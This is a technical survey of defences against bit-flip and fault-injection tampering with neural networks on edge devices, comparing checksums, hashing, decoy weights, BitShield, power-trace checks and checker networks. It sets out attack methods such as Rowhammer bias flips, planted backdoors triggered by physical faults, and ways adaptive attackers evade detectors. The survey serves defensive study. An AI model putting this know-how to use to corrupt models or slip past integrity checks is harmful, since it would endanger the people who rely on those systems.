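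The first detector for quantized models had the same limitation. *Concurrent weight encoding-based detection for bit-flip attack on neural network accelerators* selects weights from a few sensitive layers and trains a very simple neural network to encode them. During inference, the device recomputes the code and compares it with the original. According to Javaheripi and Koushanfar, this method detected 96% of attacks on ResNet-20 and all attacks on ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2. It needed 26 to 302 kilobytes, far more than HASHTAG, and its false alarm rate was 4% to 12%.

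An intact model's weights never change, so a fixed calculation on them cannot raise a false alarm on some checks and not on others. The weight-encoding detector is designed to ignore random flips that do no harm, so its false alarms are probably models with such flips that it misclassified as attacks. HASHTAG never flags an untouched layer, but it does raise an alarm for harmless flips, so comparing the two false-alarm rates directly is unfair to the older weight-encoding detector.

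### Luring the attacker to decoy weights

Liu and Wen, who helped develop the weight-encoding detector, later worked on NeuroPots. In NeuroPots, the developer makes a few weights more tempting to an attacker than the rest, instead of trying to predict which weights the attacker will choose, as in the earlier detector. The device then checks only those few weights.

Suppose a neuron outputs 10 and its connection to the next layer has a weight of 8, so it contributes 80. The developer doubles the neuron's output to 20 and halves the weight to 4, which keeps the contribution at 80 and the network's behavior the same. But flipping the weight's top bit now does more damage. Before the change, the flip would have turned the 8 into −120 and the contribution into −1,200; now it turns the 4 into −124 and the contribution into −2,480. The weight's gradient also doubles, because it is proportional to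 the neuron's output, so a gradient-guided search is more likely to pick this weight.

Liu and colleagues choose the decoy neurons at random, usually in ten layers, and multiply their outputs by at most three. A much larger factor would attract more flips from an ordinary attacker but make the decoys easy to recognize. The developer can create decoys by direct scaling, as in the example, or by briefly retraining the network.

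During inference, the device checks the decoys with the same hardware that runs the network. It feeds in a 1 at the decoy's position and 0 everywhere else, so the output is the sum of the decoy weights in one filter (the small block of weights that a layer slides across an image). The device checks the whole sum rather than just two bits, so it detects any single flip. Two opposite top-bit flips in the same filter still cancel out, as they do in RADAR's plain checksum. If a sum is wrong, the device overwrites that filter's decoy weights with a clean copy from protected storage.

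Liu and colleagues tested NeuroPots on six models with 50 attacks of each type. It detected every attack, including four adaptive types in which the attacker understood the method and tried to avoid the decoys without knowing their exact positions. Restoring the decoys brought accuracy back to within three percentage points of the original in 78% to 98% of ordinary attacks and 64% to 90% of adaptive ones, depending on the model and the type of attack. Recovery can succeed even when some flips land outside the decoys, because each flip in the search builds on the damage from earlier ones.

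The check added 1.1% to 9.7% to inference time. Detecting more than 90% of attacks by watching randomly chosen neurons instead would have required watching half the neurons, which made inference on ResNet-20 take 2.6 times as long. Liu and colleagues measured these times on a workstation with desktop graphics cards, so the results are a poor guide to the time on a small board. The clean copies of the decoys enlarged the models by 0.1% to 1.3%.

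Decoys also lowered the model's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, partly because halving an odd integer forces another rounding. They made the model easier to break, too. Under an attack limited to one flip per page of memory, the number of flips needed to ruin ResNet-20 fell from 16 to five. If the detector fails or the attacker disables it, the owner is worse off than with no decoys.

An attacker who knows exactly where the decoys are can avoid them. To counter this, Liu and colleagues add more decoys and make the other sensitive neurons less sensitive, so an attacker who avoids both has only unpromising targets left. On ResNet-20, this raised the number of flips needed from 14 to 243, with decoys making up 2.4% of the weights. Few physical attacks could flip that many specific bits. However, the tests covered only gradient-guided attacks, and an attacker who finds damaging bits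 another way may have no reason to prefer the decoys.

Random faults don't follow the gradient either. About 0.5% of the weights in ResNet-34 are decoys, so a random flip rarely hits one. HASHTAG detects only the random flips that fall in its chosen layers. RADAR covers all the weights but not all their bits equally. A random flip in the top bit always changes S_B, one in the next bit changes it about half the time, and one in the lowest bit about once in 128 times. Averaged over the eight bits, RADAR detects roughly a quarter of single random flips, mostly the larger ones. A full hash is a better fit for an unattended sensor.

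### Hashing every weight

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 covers every bit of every weight, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different model with the same hash. It doesn't need a secret key, and the defender doesn't have to predict the attacker's behaviour or choose which layers to check, but it is slow to compute.

Guo, Liu and colleagues, in *ModelShield* (2021), measured this on a desktop computer with an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. Their software hashes each layer after inference, before it releases the result. They tried SHA-256 and xxHash, a much faster hash that makes no claim to resist deliberate forgery. The times below are in milliseconds per image:

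| Model | Inference alone | SHA-256 adds | xxHash adds | xxHash in a tree adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 17.10 | 28.72 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| MobileNetV2 | 19.51 | 74.29 | 12.52 | 0.19 |
| VGG-11 | 21.03 | 164.20 | 22.12 | 0.37 |

SHA-256 made inference on VGG-11 take almost nine times as long, while the fastest version added less than 2% to inference time for every model. Most of this improvement comes from parallel hashing. A hash normally processes its input one block after another, so a large layer occupies one thread and leaves the rest of the graphics card idle. Guo and colleagues cut each layer into chunks, hash the chunks at the same time, and then hash the results together.

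More chunks shorten the first stage but lengthen the second. For a layer of n blocks in c chunks, the two stages take about (n/c − 1) + (c − 1) steps, which is smallest when c is the square root of n. A layer of 10,000 blocks would take 9,999 steps if processed in sequence, but 99 + 99 = 198 steps if split into 100 chunks of 100 blocks.

Guo and colleagues don't report results for SHA-256 in a tree. If the tree sped it up as much as it did xxHash on VGG-11, about sixtyfold, SHA-256 would add around 2.7 milliseconds, or 13%, to inference time. A single-core microcontroller would get no speedup, because a tree lets the hashing run in parallel but doesn't reduce the total work.

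Whether xxHash is good enough depends on the attacker. Guo and colleagues argue that an attacker using Rowhammer cannot forge a matching hash, because changing a weight changes the reference value in many unpredictable places, and weak cells in the same memory row flip in only one direction. They therefore store the reference values in ordinary memory next to the weights. But an attacker who can write freely to memory, as in *GPUBreach*, can replace both the weights and the reference values. An attacker who prepares a substitute model in advance also has time to look for one with the same xxHash value. To detect model replacement, the device needs a cryptographic hash and a protected reference value.

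A Merkle tree can keep that reference value very small. It is built by hashing the blocks of a model, then hashing pairs of hashes until a single root hash remains. The device has to protect only the root, which takes 32 bytes with SHA-256, and can check one block by recomputing the few hashes between that block and the root. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* uses such trees to avoid rehashing a whole model after a small update. The paper estimates that an ordinary processor needs several minutes to compute the SHA-256 hash of a 100-gigabyte model.

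These timings come from desktop and server hardware, but they allow a rough estimate for edge devices. If "several minutes" means five, the processor hashes about 330 megabytes per second and would need 35 milliseconds to hash the weights of ResNet-18. That is 18% of the inference time on the Jetson TX2. To keep hashing below 1% of the inference time, a chip would have to hash nearly 6 gigabytes per second. Many Arm processors have special instructions for SHA-256. A small microcontroller without them would be much slower, so the developer has to measure the speed on the actual device.

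A device that can't hash all its weights for every image can hash a portion each time. At 30 images per second, it could hash one thirtieth of the weights with each image and cover the whole model once a second. A bit flip in a part it has just checked then goes unnoticed until the device checks that part again. The researcher Qiang Zeng describes this problem in IT Brew's *This threat is not easily discoverable, and solutions have their limitations* (2025): "When you check this weight, the attacker may be attacking another weight."

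## What does a check of the weights miss?

Hashing every weight for every image still leaves ways to corrupt a model's answers. Those answers also depend on the high-precision tensors, the program code that does the arithmetic, and intermediate results that exist only briefly. Weights can change just after a check, and the reference value may come from a model that was already malicious.

### High-precision tensors

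CoarseHammer, the attack that Abumandour and colleagues developed, exploits a difference in how quantized models store weights and biases. In the earlier example, flipping the top bit of a weight changed a layer's sum from 500 to −12,300. That shift of 12,800 is the largest that a single flip in that weight can cause with the same input. A bias is stored in 32 bits and added directly to the sum, so flipping any of its upper 18 bits shifts the sum by more than that. The bias is also added to every result that its filter produces, whatever the input.

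An attacker doesn't need to choose which bit of a high-precision tensor to flip. Abumandour and colleagues flipped single random bits in a ResNet-18 that sorts small pictures into ten classes. The median drop in accuracy was 75 percentage points for a flip in a high-precision tensor and 0 for a flip in a quantized one.

They then attacked six small classifiers with up to 32 flips and four language models with up to 64. Under ideal fault placement, where every targeted bit flips, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing in 81.5% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. The median successful run took 14 flips on the most resistant classifier and 24 on the most resistant language model. Storing the weights of two classifiers in 6 or 4 bits did not protect them, because their biases still had 32 bits.

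The server attack mentioned earlier ran on a machine with an Intel processor and two DDR4 memory modules. It took 24 to 32 seconds and flipped an average of two to 14 bits in each classifier, and about 130 in each language model. Nine of the ten models ended with accuracy below random guessing or within 0.3 percentage points of it. The accuracy of the tenth, ResNet-50, fell from 96.1% to 13.4%, compared with 11.2% for random guessing. Fewer than 3% of the attacks on classifiers crashed the program, which would have revealed that something was wrong.

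The server's memory was unusually weak, with 37 flippable bits per million. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey of 40 DDR4 modules for its simulations, and the averages for the four manufacturers in that survey ranged from 0.16 to 26 flippable bits per million. CoarseHammer may not need such weak memory, since it still succeeded in up to 84% of simulated runs at 0.01 flippable bits per million. But the attacker must share the machine with the model and know the network's architecture, and the tensors must be in DRAM. This attack cannot reach an edge accelerator that keeps its biases in on-chip memory.

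RADAR and HASHTAG leave the high-precision tensors unprotected because they check only 8-bit weights, and only the weights or bits that a gradient-guided search tends to pick. Li and colleagues, like Javaheripi and Koushanfar, deliberately exclude random flips as too weak to count as an attack. That is reasonable for flips spread over a whole model, since 8-bit tensors hold 90% to 99.8% of the parameter bits in the six classifiers, but not when an attacker aims random flips at the high-precision tensors.

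Abumandour and colleagues did not run CoarseHammer against either detector, but the result follows from what the detectors check. They tested two other defences. Limiting each layer's outputs to their normal range made no difference, because integer arithmetic already clips outputs to nearly the same limits, and a ruined channel stays at a permitted extreme. Aegis, which takes the answer to each input from a randomly chosen exit in the network, raised the median number of flips needed on ResNet-18 from four to six.

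A hash of every parameter, including the biases, would detect the attack. Including the biases adds little computation. The 1,000-class version of ResNet-18 has about 5,800 biases, which take up 23 kilobytes, or 0.2% of the space its weights need. A device too slow to hash all its weights for every image could still hash all its biases each time and spread the hashing of its weights over many images.

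Another reason to do this applies to small sensors. DS-CNN, a network with 22,600 parameters that recognizes spoken commands, keeps almost 10% of its parameter bits in 32-bit tensors. Random flips across all its parameters reduced its accuracy to chance in a third of runs. Accidental faults are therefore more dangerous for a network this small than the results on ResNet-18 suggest.

### Scale factors

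After each layer, the device converts its 32-bit sums into 8-bit inputs for the next layer by dividing them by a scale factor, which often applies to the whole layer. *One Flip Away from Chaos* (Gongye and Fei, 2024) gives an example in which a flip in the top bit turns a scale factor of 134 into 6. A sum of 6,700 should become 50, but dividing by 6 gives 1,117, which the device clips to 127. Most other sums also end up at either end of the 8-bit range, so the layer passes on very little information.

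Gongye and Fei flipped the top bit of each layer's scale factor, one layer at a time. More than half of these flips in ResNet-18, and 35% in ResNet-50, reduced accuracy on 1,000 classes to 0.1%, the level of guessing. Layers near the input were more sensitive. Flips did less damage in layers with a shortcut around them because some information still got through.

The flips were edits to the model, not faults in physical memory. With one scale factor per layer, a network has only a few such bits, so an attacker using Rowhammer would rarely find a weak cell in the right place. Biases are a much larger target. Some models use a separate scale factor for each channel, which should limit the damage from one flip.

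A developer must find the scale factors before checking them. PyTorch's TorchScript format stores them as data next to the weights. The AMD-Xilinx DPU, an accelerator used in Subaru cars, stores them inside its program instructions. Gongye and Fei discovered this by comparing compiled models and seeing that the code changed with the scale factors. On this accelerator, even a hash of the whole data region would not cover the scale factors.

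They also flipped every bit of a small digit classifier for the DPU, one at a time, and ran each altered version on a real board. About a fifth of the 47,000 bits caused a serious failure:

| Effect of flipping one bit | Share of bits |
|---|---|
| No change in accuracy | 63.9% |
| Minor loss of accuracy | 14.9% |
| Program failed to run | 8.7% |
| Whole system froze | 8.1% |
| Severe loss of accuracy | 4.5% |

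Only 0.33% of the bits in the weights and biases were critical, compared with 22% to 35% of those in the code. Crashes and freezes are easy to notice, so a detector is most needed for the 4.5% that silently ruin accuracy.

Gongye and Fei warn that a checksum of the whole file could add high overhead, but the overhead is trivial for a file of 5.8 kilobytes. Weights and biases made up only about 9% of this model's file. In a large network the weights probably take up much more of the file, so a device that already hashes them would have a smaller share left to hash. Hashing the whole model in memory is the safest choice when the developer doesn't know where the format keeps its scale factors.

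### Code

Developers often compile a model for an edge device into a standalone program that contains both the weights and the instructions for the calculation. Chen and colleagues flipped every bit in the code of 13 such programs, one at a time. On average, 2.9% of these single flips reduced the model to random guessing. In one example, the flip turned a copy instruction into an early exit, so the program would skip the rest of a layer's work. The hash of the weights still matches after such a flip because the weights are unchanged.

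*BITSHIELD* describes quantized and floating-point models as about equally vulnerable, but its own counts are mixed. The quantized versions of two networks had less than half as many critical code bits as the floating-point versions, while the quantized version of a third had more. Each quantized program still had over 11,000 bits, any one of which could ruin it if flipped. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023), an earlier paper by the same six researchers, covers 16 compiled models. Of its successful Rowhammer attacks, 71.1% needed one bit flip and 95.6% needed at most three.

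A checksum can detect changes to the code, but the routine that compares checksums is also code, and flipping one bit in it can disable the comparison. BitShield, the defence Chen and colleagues built, therefore combines a checksum with a test of the model's answers.

Before each layer, BitShield computes a checksum of the program's code and deliberately crashes the program if the result is wrong. After the last layer, a second routine, the guard, measures how strongly the last layer's weights would have to change to turn the model's answer back into a uniform guess. It calculates a gradient for this and adds up the absolute values to get a single number. The developer first records this number for all the training data. In service, the guard accepts numbers between these limits:

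lower limit = minimum − 0.3 × (average − minimum)

upper limit = maximum + 0.3 × (maximum − average)

If the training data gave numbers from 2 to 12 with an average of 5, the guard would accept anything from 1.1 to 14.1.

BitShield ties the two parts together so that an attacker cannot simply disable the comparison. During compilation, it scrambles some numbers the guard needs by XORing them with the correct checksum. At run time, the guard unscrambles them with a freshly computed checksum. For example, 5 scrambled with a checksum of 12 becomes 9, and applying 12 again restores the 5. If altered code gives a checksum of 13, the 9 becomes 4 instead. The guard then calculates with wrong numbers, and its result will probably fall outside the limits.

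Chen and colleagues tested BitShield on ten floating-point programs, using simulated memory with five levels of vulnerability. The attackers knew how it worked and succeeded if they lowered accuracy by at least 3% without causing a crash or an alarm. BitShield stopped all 5,000 attacks on code and 92.5% of the 2,500 attacks on weights. The often-quoted rate of 97.5% is the average over two types of code attack and one type of weight attack, so a different mix of attacks would change it.

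Nearly half of the code attacks failed at the planning stage, because the attacker found no bits that would both do damage and avoid detection. Every code attack succeeded on the unprotected programs, so these failures still count in BitShield's favour. Attacks on weights were more of a problem, and their success rate rose to about 15% when attackers avoided up to 90% of the weight bits that most affect the guard. A full hash of the weights would catch these attacks, so BitShield is better used alongside such a hash than in place of it.

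The defence added 2.47% to inference time on average. The most it added was 8.22%, for a network with 1,000 classes, because its work grows with the number of classes. It raised no false alarms on ordinary test images at the recommended setting. The times come from a 32-core desktop processor, and the defence was not tested on quantized models. The gradient may be slow to compute on a small device that only has hardware for integer arithmetic.

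BitShield protects only the compiled model's own code. Many models instead call a shared mathematics library, and FrameFlip, an attack from 2024, corrupts a model's results by flipping a bit in such a library. The attack doesn't depend on a particular model, because many models use the same library.

Other systems use just-in-time compilation, which compiles parts of the model on the machine while the model runs. *JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacked the control code that decides which compiled part to run and when to send work to the graphics card. In Rowhammer attacks on four language models, one flipped bit either produced gibberish or left the output correct but made each request 97 to 125 times slower. Checks of the weights and of the answers would both miss the slowdown, but a time limit on each inference would catch it. The experiments used servers with graphics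 cards, so they are only indirect evidence about edge devices.

A hash that covers the program, its libraries and this control code would catch most of what a check of the weights misses. The hash check should run from protected on-chip memory, so that bit flips in DRAM cannot disable it. Code that the device generates is harder to check, because the developer may not have an identical copy from which to compute a reference value.

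### Faults that leave the stored weights intact

Some faults change a value only while the processor reads it, as in the laser attack on a microcontroller's flash. A detector can catch these if it checks the same loaded copy that the calculation uses. Other faults change a value only during the calculation itself, and the detector cannot catch those.

In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) combined a calculation fault with a backdoor, a hidden response built into the network before delivery. They ran small 8-bit image classifiers on Arm Cortex-M4 microcontrollers. An electromagnetic pulse near the chip, or a brief disturbance of its power supply, changed one byte of the input or of an intermediate result. The backdoored network then assigned the image to the attacker's chosen class.

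In the convolutional layers, power disturbances produced the intended single-byte fault almost every time, while electromagnetic pulses succeeded in 6% to 20% of attempts. The fault made the backdoored network give the attacker's answer for every test image. The network otherwise worked normally, and the same fault did not noticeably affect a network without the backdoor.

Chen and colleagues leave intermediate results out of BitShield's threat model because the device overwrites them with each new input, so an attacker would have to repeat the fault every time. This makes sense if the attacker wants to ruin a classifier permanently from a distance, but it is less convincing if the attacker is standing next to a camera and needs only one wrong answer. The experiment made timing easier for the attacker, though, because the researchers added signals to the program marking when each target operation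 began.

The standard remedy is to do the calculation twice and compare the results. Hommes and colleagues applied a version of this to the step that copies the input. For each value x, the processor generates a random number r, calculates (x + r) − r, and then repeats this with a new random number. Both results should equal x, so the comparison fails if a fault changes one of them. The processor also reads back the stored result to check that it was written correctly.

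In 500 attempts with electromagnetic pulses, this check raised an alarm 21.4% of the time and no attack succeeded. Two well-timed faults could still defeat it. The researchers couldn't produce them because their equipment was too slow, but they note that another commercial device can fire pulses much closer together.

The slowdown is much greater for the multiplications that make up most of a network's computation. The protected version of the main multiply-and-add instruction takes ten instructions instead of one, so using it throughout would make inference roughly ten times slower. Running the whole inference twice without the random numbers would only double the time. This should catch almost all random faults, but a skilled attacker could try to repeat the same fault in both runs.

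Repeating the calculation does not replace a hash. If a stored weight has changed, both runs use the wrong weight and give the same wrong answer.

### Changes between check and use

A detector that runs at intervals leaves the weights unchecked between runs. Li and colleagues mention that attackers can exploit this by changing weights at runtime. RADAR avoids the problem by checking weights in the cache, but only if the processor fetches each weight from DRAM only once per inference, as Li and colleagues assume. The largest layers of ResNet-18 have 2.4 million weights each, more than many small caches can hold. If the processor discards some checked weights and fetches them again, the second copy goes unchecked.

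The order of checking and calculating also matters. If the device checks a layer before using it, a bit can flip between the two steps, and the wrong answer goes out even though the check passed. If the device calculates first and checks before it releases the answer, the flipped bit is still in memory and the check finds it. ModelShield, the hashing software by Guo and colleagues, follows this order. It adds delay because the device has to hold back each answer until the check finishes.

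An attacker with full write access can also get around this by restoring the original weights before each check. Rowhammer is poorly suited to that, because a weak cell usually flips in only one direction. The most reliable solution is to copy the weights into on-chip memory that the attacker cannot write to, then check and use that copy. Small microcontrollers may have room for one layer at a time, while larger devices may need dedicated hardware.

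### Models that were malicious from the start

A matching hash proves only that the model is the one from which the developer computed the reference value. If that model already had a backdoor, the model will still pass every check.

Hommes and colleagues planted backdoors in two ways, and a hash computed early helps against only the first. In the first, they edited the weights of a finished, quantized network, which required no training data. A developer who computes the reference hash on a trusted machine immediately after quantization would detect such an edit made later in the supply chain. In the second, they altered 10% of the training examples so that the network learned the backdoor during training. No reference hash can reveal this backdoor, because a clean version of the network never existed.

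Testing a model before release can catch some backdoors, but not reliably. Hommes and colleagues tried four established methods on their networks. On the digit classifier, all four found a backdoor triggered by a changed pixel, but only one found a backdoor triggered by a fault in the second layer. On a classifier for ordinary photographs, none found the second-layer version. Most of these methods search for suspicious patterns in the input, where the second-layer trigger never appears.

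A similar problem arises on devices that keep training their model on new data. Every update changes the weights, so the device or the developer has to compute new reference values. If a bit flips before they do, the damage becomes part of the approved model. In the fine-tuning tests by Abumandour and colleagues, training changed up to 40% of the 8-bit weights. The device can reduce the risk of approving a damaged model by checking the old weights just before an update and testing the new model's accuracy afterward, before approving it.

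### What each check covers

The table assumes that the check itself works correctly and reads the same copy of the model that the device uses.

| Check | 8-bit weights | High-precision tensors | Code | Faults during calculation | Malicious from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check bits for groups of weights (RADAR) | Mainly top bits | No | No | No | No |
| Hash of selected layers (HASHTAG) | Only in those layers | No | No | No | No |
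| Decoy weights (NeuroPots) | Only the decoys | No | No | No | No |
| Hash of every parameter | Yes | Yes, if it includes biases and scale factors | No | No | No |
| Hash of parameters, program and libraries | Yes | Yes | Yes, except code generated on the device | No | No |
| BitShield | Most tested attacks | Not tested | All tested attacks on the model's own code | Not tested | No |
| Repeated calculation | No | No | No | Most single faults | No |
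| Backdoor tests before release | No | No | No | No | Sometimes |

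## Can tampering be noticed from the model's behaviour?

Hashing detects tampering only if the device can read the weights and the damage stays in memory. A company that licenses a model may receive it sealed, with its weights kept secret by the vendor, so it cannot hash them. A fault during the calculation leaves no altered bit in memory. In both cases, the tampering may still show in the model's answers, the values inside its layers or the power the chip draws.

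A device can check a model's behaviour by running it on a fixed test input with a known result, or by monitoring it while it handles real inputs. A fixed test finds only damage that is still there when the test runs. Live monitoring can also catch a temporary fault, but the detector then has to tell whether an odd result comes from a corrupted model or an unusual input.

### Test inputs that react to small weight changes

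The fixed test began with models on rented servers. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) considers a customer who uploads a model to a cloud service and can afterwards only send inputs and read the outputs. A hash from the service proves little, because a dishonest service can return the hash of the original model. Ordinary test images are inefficient, because a subtly altered model still gives the right output for most of them. *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), by the same researchers, explains how to make better test images, called sensitive samples.

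A weight affects the output more when the input it multiplies is large. If a weight changes from 0.05 to 0.06, its contribution rises by 0.01 for an input of 1 and by 0.1 for an input of 10. He and colleagues measure this effect for a whole set of weights W and every output f_i of the network:

sensitivity = sum over all outputs i of ‖∂f_i/∂W‖²

The size of the gradient measures how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in its weights. A program starts from an ordinary photograph and adjusts its pixels step by step to raise this sensitivity, stopping before the picture looks noticeably different. The owner makes such pictures using an intact copy of the model and records its answers. If the deployed model later gives a different answer to one of these pictures, it has changed.

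One sample leaves some weights untested. If a neuron outputs 0 for that sample, small changes to the weights connected to it don't affect the model's answer. He et al. therefore generated 500 samples and selected a few that together activate as many neurons as possible.

They tried four kinds of tampering and looked only at the model's top answer for each sample. The table gives the share of trials in which no sample revealed the change:

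| Tampering | 1 sample | 2 samples | 3 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face recognizer | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% |
| Retraining to misread stop signs | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Retraining to read stop signs as one particular speed limit | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Compression to save storage | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% |

The customer needed three sensitive samples or 38 ordinary photographs to keep the rate of missing the backdoor to one in 10,000 trials. The results for compression are less certain, because He and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.04% with eight samples in one table but report in another that they needed 18 to reach 0.1%.

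An intact model cannot cause a false alarm if the same input always produces the same output. A quantized model's integer arithmetic meets this condition, provided the owner records the answers from the quantized version.

The method may work less well against bit flips. He et al. designed their samples to react to weights in the last layer, because all the attacks they knew of changed that layer, but a gradient-guided bit search can target bits in any layer. The four attacks they tested also retrained or compressed the model, which changes many weights at once, while a single flipped bit might not change the top answer for any sample. An attacker who controls the device could also answer the test with a clean copy of the model, which matters when a server tests the device remotely.

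### Comparing power use on a microcontroller

A processor's power draw depends partly on the numbers it is processing, so altered weights change the power draw slightly. *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) uses this to check licensed models on microcontrollers without reading any weights.

In Michscan, the owner runs the intact model 500 times on one fixed input before deployment and records the power use each time. A filter removes most of the noise. One recording, chosen at random, becomes the template, and the owner calculates how closely each of the other 499 matches it. In service, the device runs the same input five more times and compares those recordings with the template. A Mann-Whitney U-test then ranks the old and new similarity scores together. Michscan raises an alarm if the new scores cluster so strongly at one end of the ranking that this would happen by chance less than once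 in 100,000 times.

Paul and Zuzak tested Michscan on four small models running on an Arm Cortex-M4, with 100 altered versions of each model for each of three attacks. The hardest attack to detect changed only four weights in the last layer. With five recordings per check, Michscan detected all 1,200 altered models and raised no false alarms in 400 checks of intact ones. Recording only the last layer was enough, because any change that affects the model's answer must also affect what happens in that layer.

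Even with no false alarms in 400 checks, the true rate could still be about 0.75%, or 11 false alarms a day for a device that checks itself every minute. With three recordings per check, Michscan flagged 26% to 77% of the intact cases, depending on the model. The threshold would keep false alarms near one in 100,000 for any number of recordings if the test's assumptions held, so these results are a reason to doubt those assumptions.

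Paul and Zuzak point out that the test needs at least five values to be valid. But too small a sample normally makes a rank test miss real differences rather than produce so many false positives. One possible cause is that recordings made close together are not independent, for instance because the chip has warmed up. That should affect groups of five as well, so the perfect result needs to be checked on other devices and at other temperatures.

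Paul and Zuzak acknowledge that heat or a failing component can change a device's power use without tampering. Each device also needs its own 500 recordings, and a new set after every model update. Their equipment sampled the voltage 96 million times a second, and hardware that fast is a lot to add to a cheap sensor.

### A small network that checks a large one

*DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020; a different team from RADAR's) monitors real inputs by running a much smaller network, the checker, alongside the main one. If both choose the same class, the device accepts the answer. Otherwise, the main network processes the image again, and the device accepts the second answer even if it differs from the checker's.

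The checker makes more mistakes than the main network, so they sometimes disagree without any fault. The extra computation is therefore

extra cost = cost of checker + share of disagreements × cost of main network

The best checker balances its own computation against how often it disagrees with the main network, since each disagreement triggers a second run. A checker that needs 1% of the main network's computation but disagrees on 20% of images increases computation by 21%. One that needs 5% and disagrees on 8% increases it by 13%, and one that needs 10% and disagrees on 6% increases it by 16%. The researchers train the checker to imitate the main network, including its mistakes, because correcting a mistake would only trigger a pointless second run.

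They also let the checker treat some classes as one. If it doesn't have to tell cats from dogs, it disagrees less often, but it can no longer catch a fault that makes the model label a cat as a dog. The developer can merge only the classes that are safe to confuse, keeping others, such as stop and yield signs, separate.

The tests used 8-bit models and simulated bit flips. "Caught" means that the two networks disagreed when a fault had changed the main network's answer:

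| Task | Extra computation | Random faults caught | Gradient-guided flips caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes | 9.1% | 75.9% | 97.9% |
| Traffic signs, 43 classes | 2.6% | 94.9% | 99.2% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 27.4% | 80.8% | 99.6% |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 36.8% | 83.0% | 99.98% |

A simpler check that only tests whether each layer's outputs stay within their normal range caught 3% to 13% of the same random faults. The abstract's claim of removing 90% of the risk for about 10% extra computation does not hold for the larger tasks in this table. With 100 classes, Li and colleagues reached those figures by protecting only the quarter of classes that the main network recognizes most reliably.

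DeepDyve assumes that a fault will not recur when the model is run a second time. This is reasonable for a brief disturbance during the calculation, and the second run then gives the right answer. A flipped bit in DRAM corrupts both runs, so the device accepts the wrong answer. The high figures for gradient-guided flips therefore show that the checker detected a problem, not that the device recovered.

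A device could detect lasting damage by counting how often the main network and the checker disagree. On the ten-class task, they normally disagree on about 8% of images. A ruined main network would agree with the checker only by chance, so the disagreement rate would rise to about 90%.

### Activation counters inside the chip

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) adds counters to the accelerator chip that summarize the intermediate results, or activations, of each layer. The counters measure the share of activations close to zero, the average, the spread, how often extreme values occur, and how far the overall pattern has drifted from a stored profile of the clean model. A small neural network on the chip, with layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons, classifies the readings as clean or corrupted.

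The counters and classifier need only a few kilobytes, so they fit in the chip's own memory, where Rowhammer can't flip their bits. The overhead doesn't depend on how many bits an attacker flips. The design adds about 10% to inference time, under 4% to chip area and about 2.5% to energy use. Nobody has built the chip, so these figures are estimates from a circuit design, relative to a scaled-up version of an older accelerator.

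Detection reached 98% on vision models and ranged from 74% to 95% on language models. For 8-bit versions of three vision models, it was between 95.4% and 96.9%. When attackers chose their flips to disturb the counters as little as possible, detection was still about 94%.

Rahaman and colleagues measured these detection rates with a combination of three classifiers running as software on a graphics card, and give no separate results for the smaller on-chip network. The measurements they rank as most useful include the model's loss, which is its error relative to the correct answer. A camera in service has no correct answer to compare against, so a detector that depends on the loss would probably do worse there.

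After an alarm, BARE-AI looks for the damaged layer. For each layer, it calculates how far each reading has moved from its value in the clean profile, as a proportion of that value, and averages the results. If the share of near-zero activations falls from 0.60 to 0.45 and the average activation rises from 2.0 to 2.5, both have moved by 25%, so the layer scores 0.25. BARE-AI then selects layers with unusually high scores for repair.

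The repair needs no golden copy, only the mean and standard deviation of each layer's original weights. It resets any weight that lies too many standard deviations from the mean:

z = (weight − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose a layer's integer weights have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and the repair sets any weight more than 4 standard deviations from the mean to 0. If a bit flip turns a 5 into −123, the weight is 12.3 standard deviations below the mean, so the repair sets it to 0 and the error shrinks from 128 to 5. But the repair also erases an intact weight of 50 and leaves a damaged weight of 30 unchanged.

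| Model | Before attack | After attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 0.1% | 67.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 5.2% | 72.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (language) | 67.3% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
| BERT-Large (language) | 91.0% | 1.25% | 9.0% |

Rahaman and colleagues attribute the poor results on language models to the remaining errors building up through the many layers. The repair also worked poorly on vision models when the attack reversed the signs of large weights. After 100 such flips, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes from 29.3% to only 46.9%, compared with 93.1% before the attack. The filter cannot distinguish reversed weights from intact ones if the mean is near 0, because a weight of 50 and one of −50 are then about equally far from it.

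It is unclear how well the repair works on 8-bit vision models. The paper lists "recovery" figures of 91% to 93% for them, but these cannot be ordinary accuracy, because the same table gives 93.8% for an unquantized model whose accuracy was at most 85% before the attack.

### From a false-alarm rate to alarms per day

A camera that runs its model ten times a second makes 864,000 inferences a day. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per inference, an intact model would cause 864 false alarms a day. BARE-AI's reported rates are mostly between 3% and 4%, and at 3.6% the camera would raise about 31,000 false alarms a day. Nobody could investigate that many, and a camera that stopped for each one would rarely be running.

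Lasting damage affects successive inferences, so a device can wait for several alarms in a row before it reacts. If false alarms are independent and each inference has probability p of causing one, the chance of k false alarms in a row is p^k. The table gives this probability for both false-alarm rates. It also gives the average delay before a corrupted model triggers k alarms in a row, for detectors that catch 98% or 74% of corrupted inferences.

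| Alarms required in a row | False alarms a day at 0.1% | False alarms a day at 3.6% | Delay at 98% detection | Delay at 74% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 864 | 31,000 | 0.10 s | 0.14 s |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1,100 | 0.21 s | 0.32 s |
| 3 | 0.0009 | 40 | 0.31 s | 0.56 s |
| 5 | almost none | 0.05 | 0.53 s | 1.35 s |

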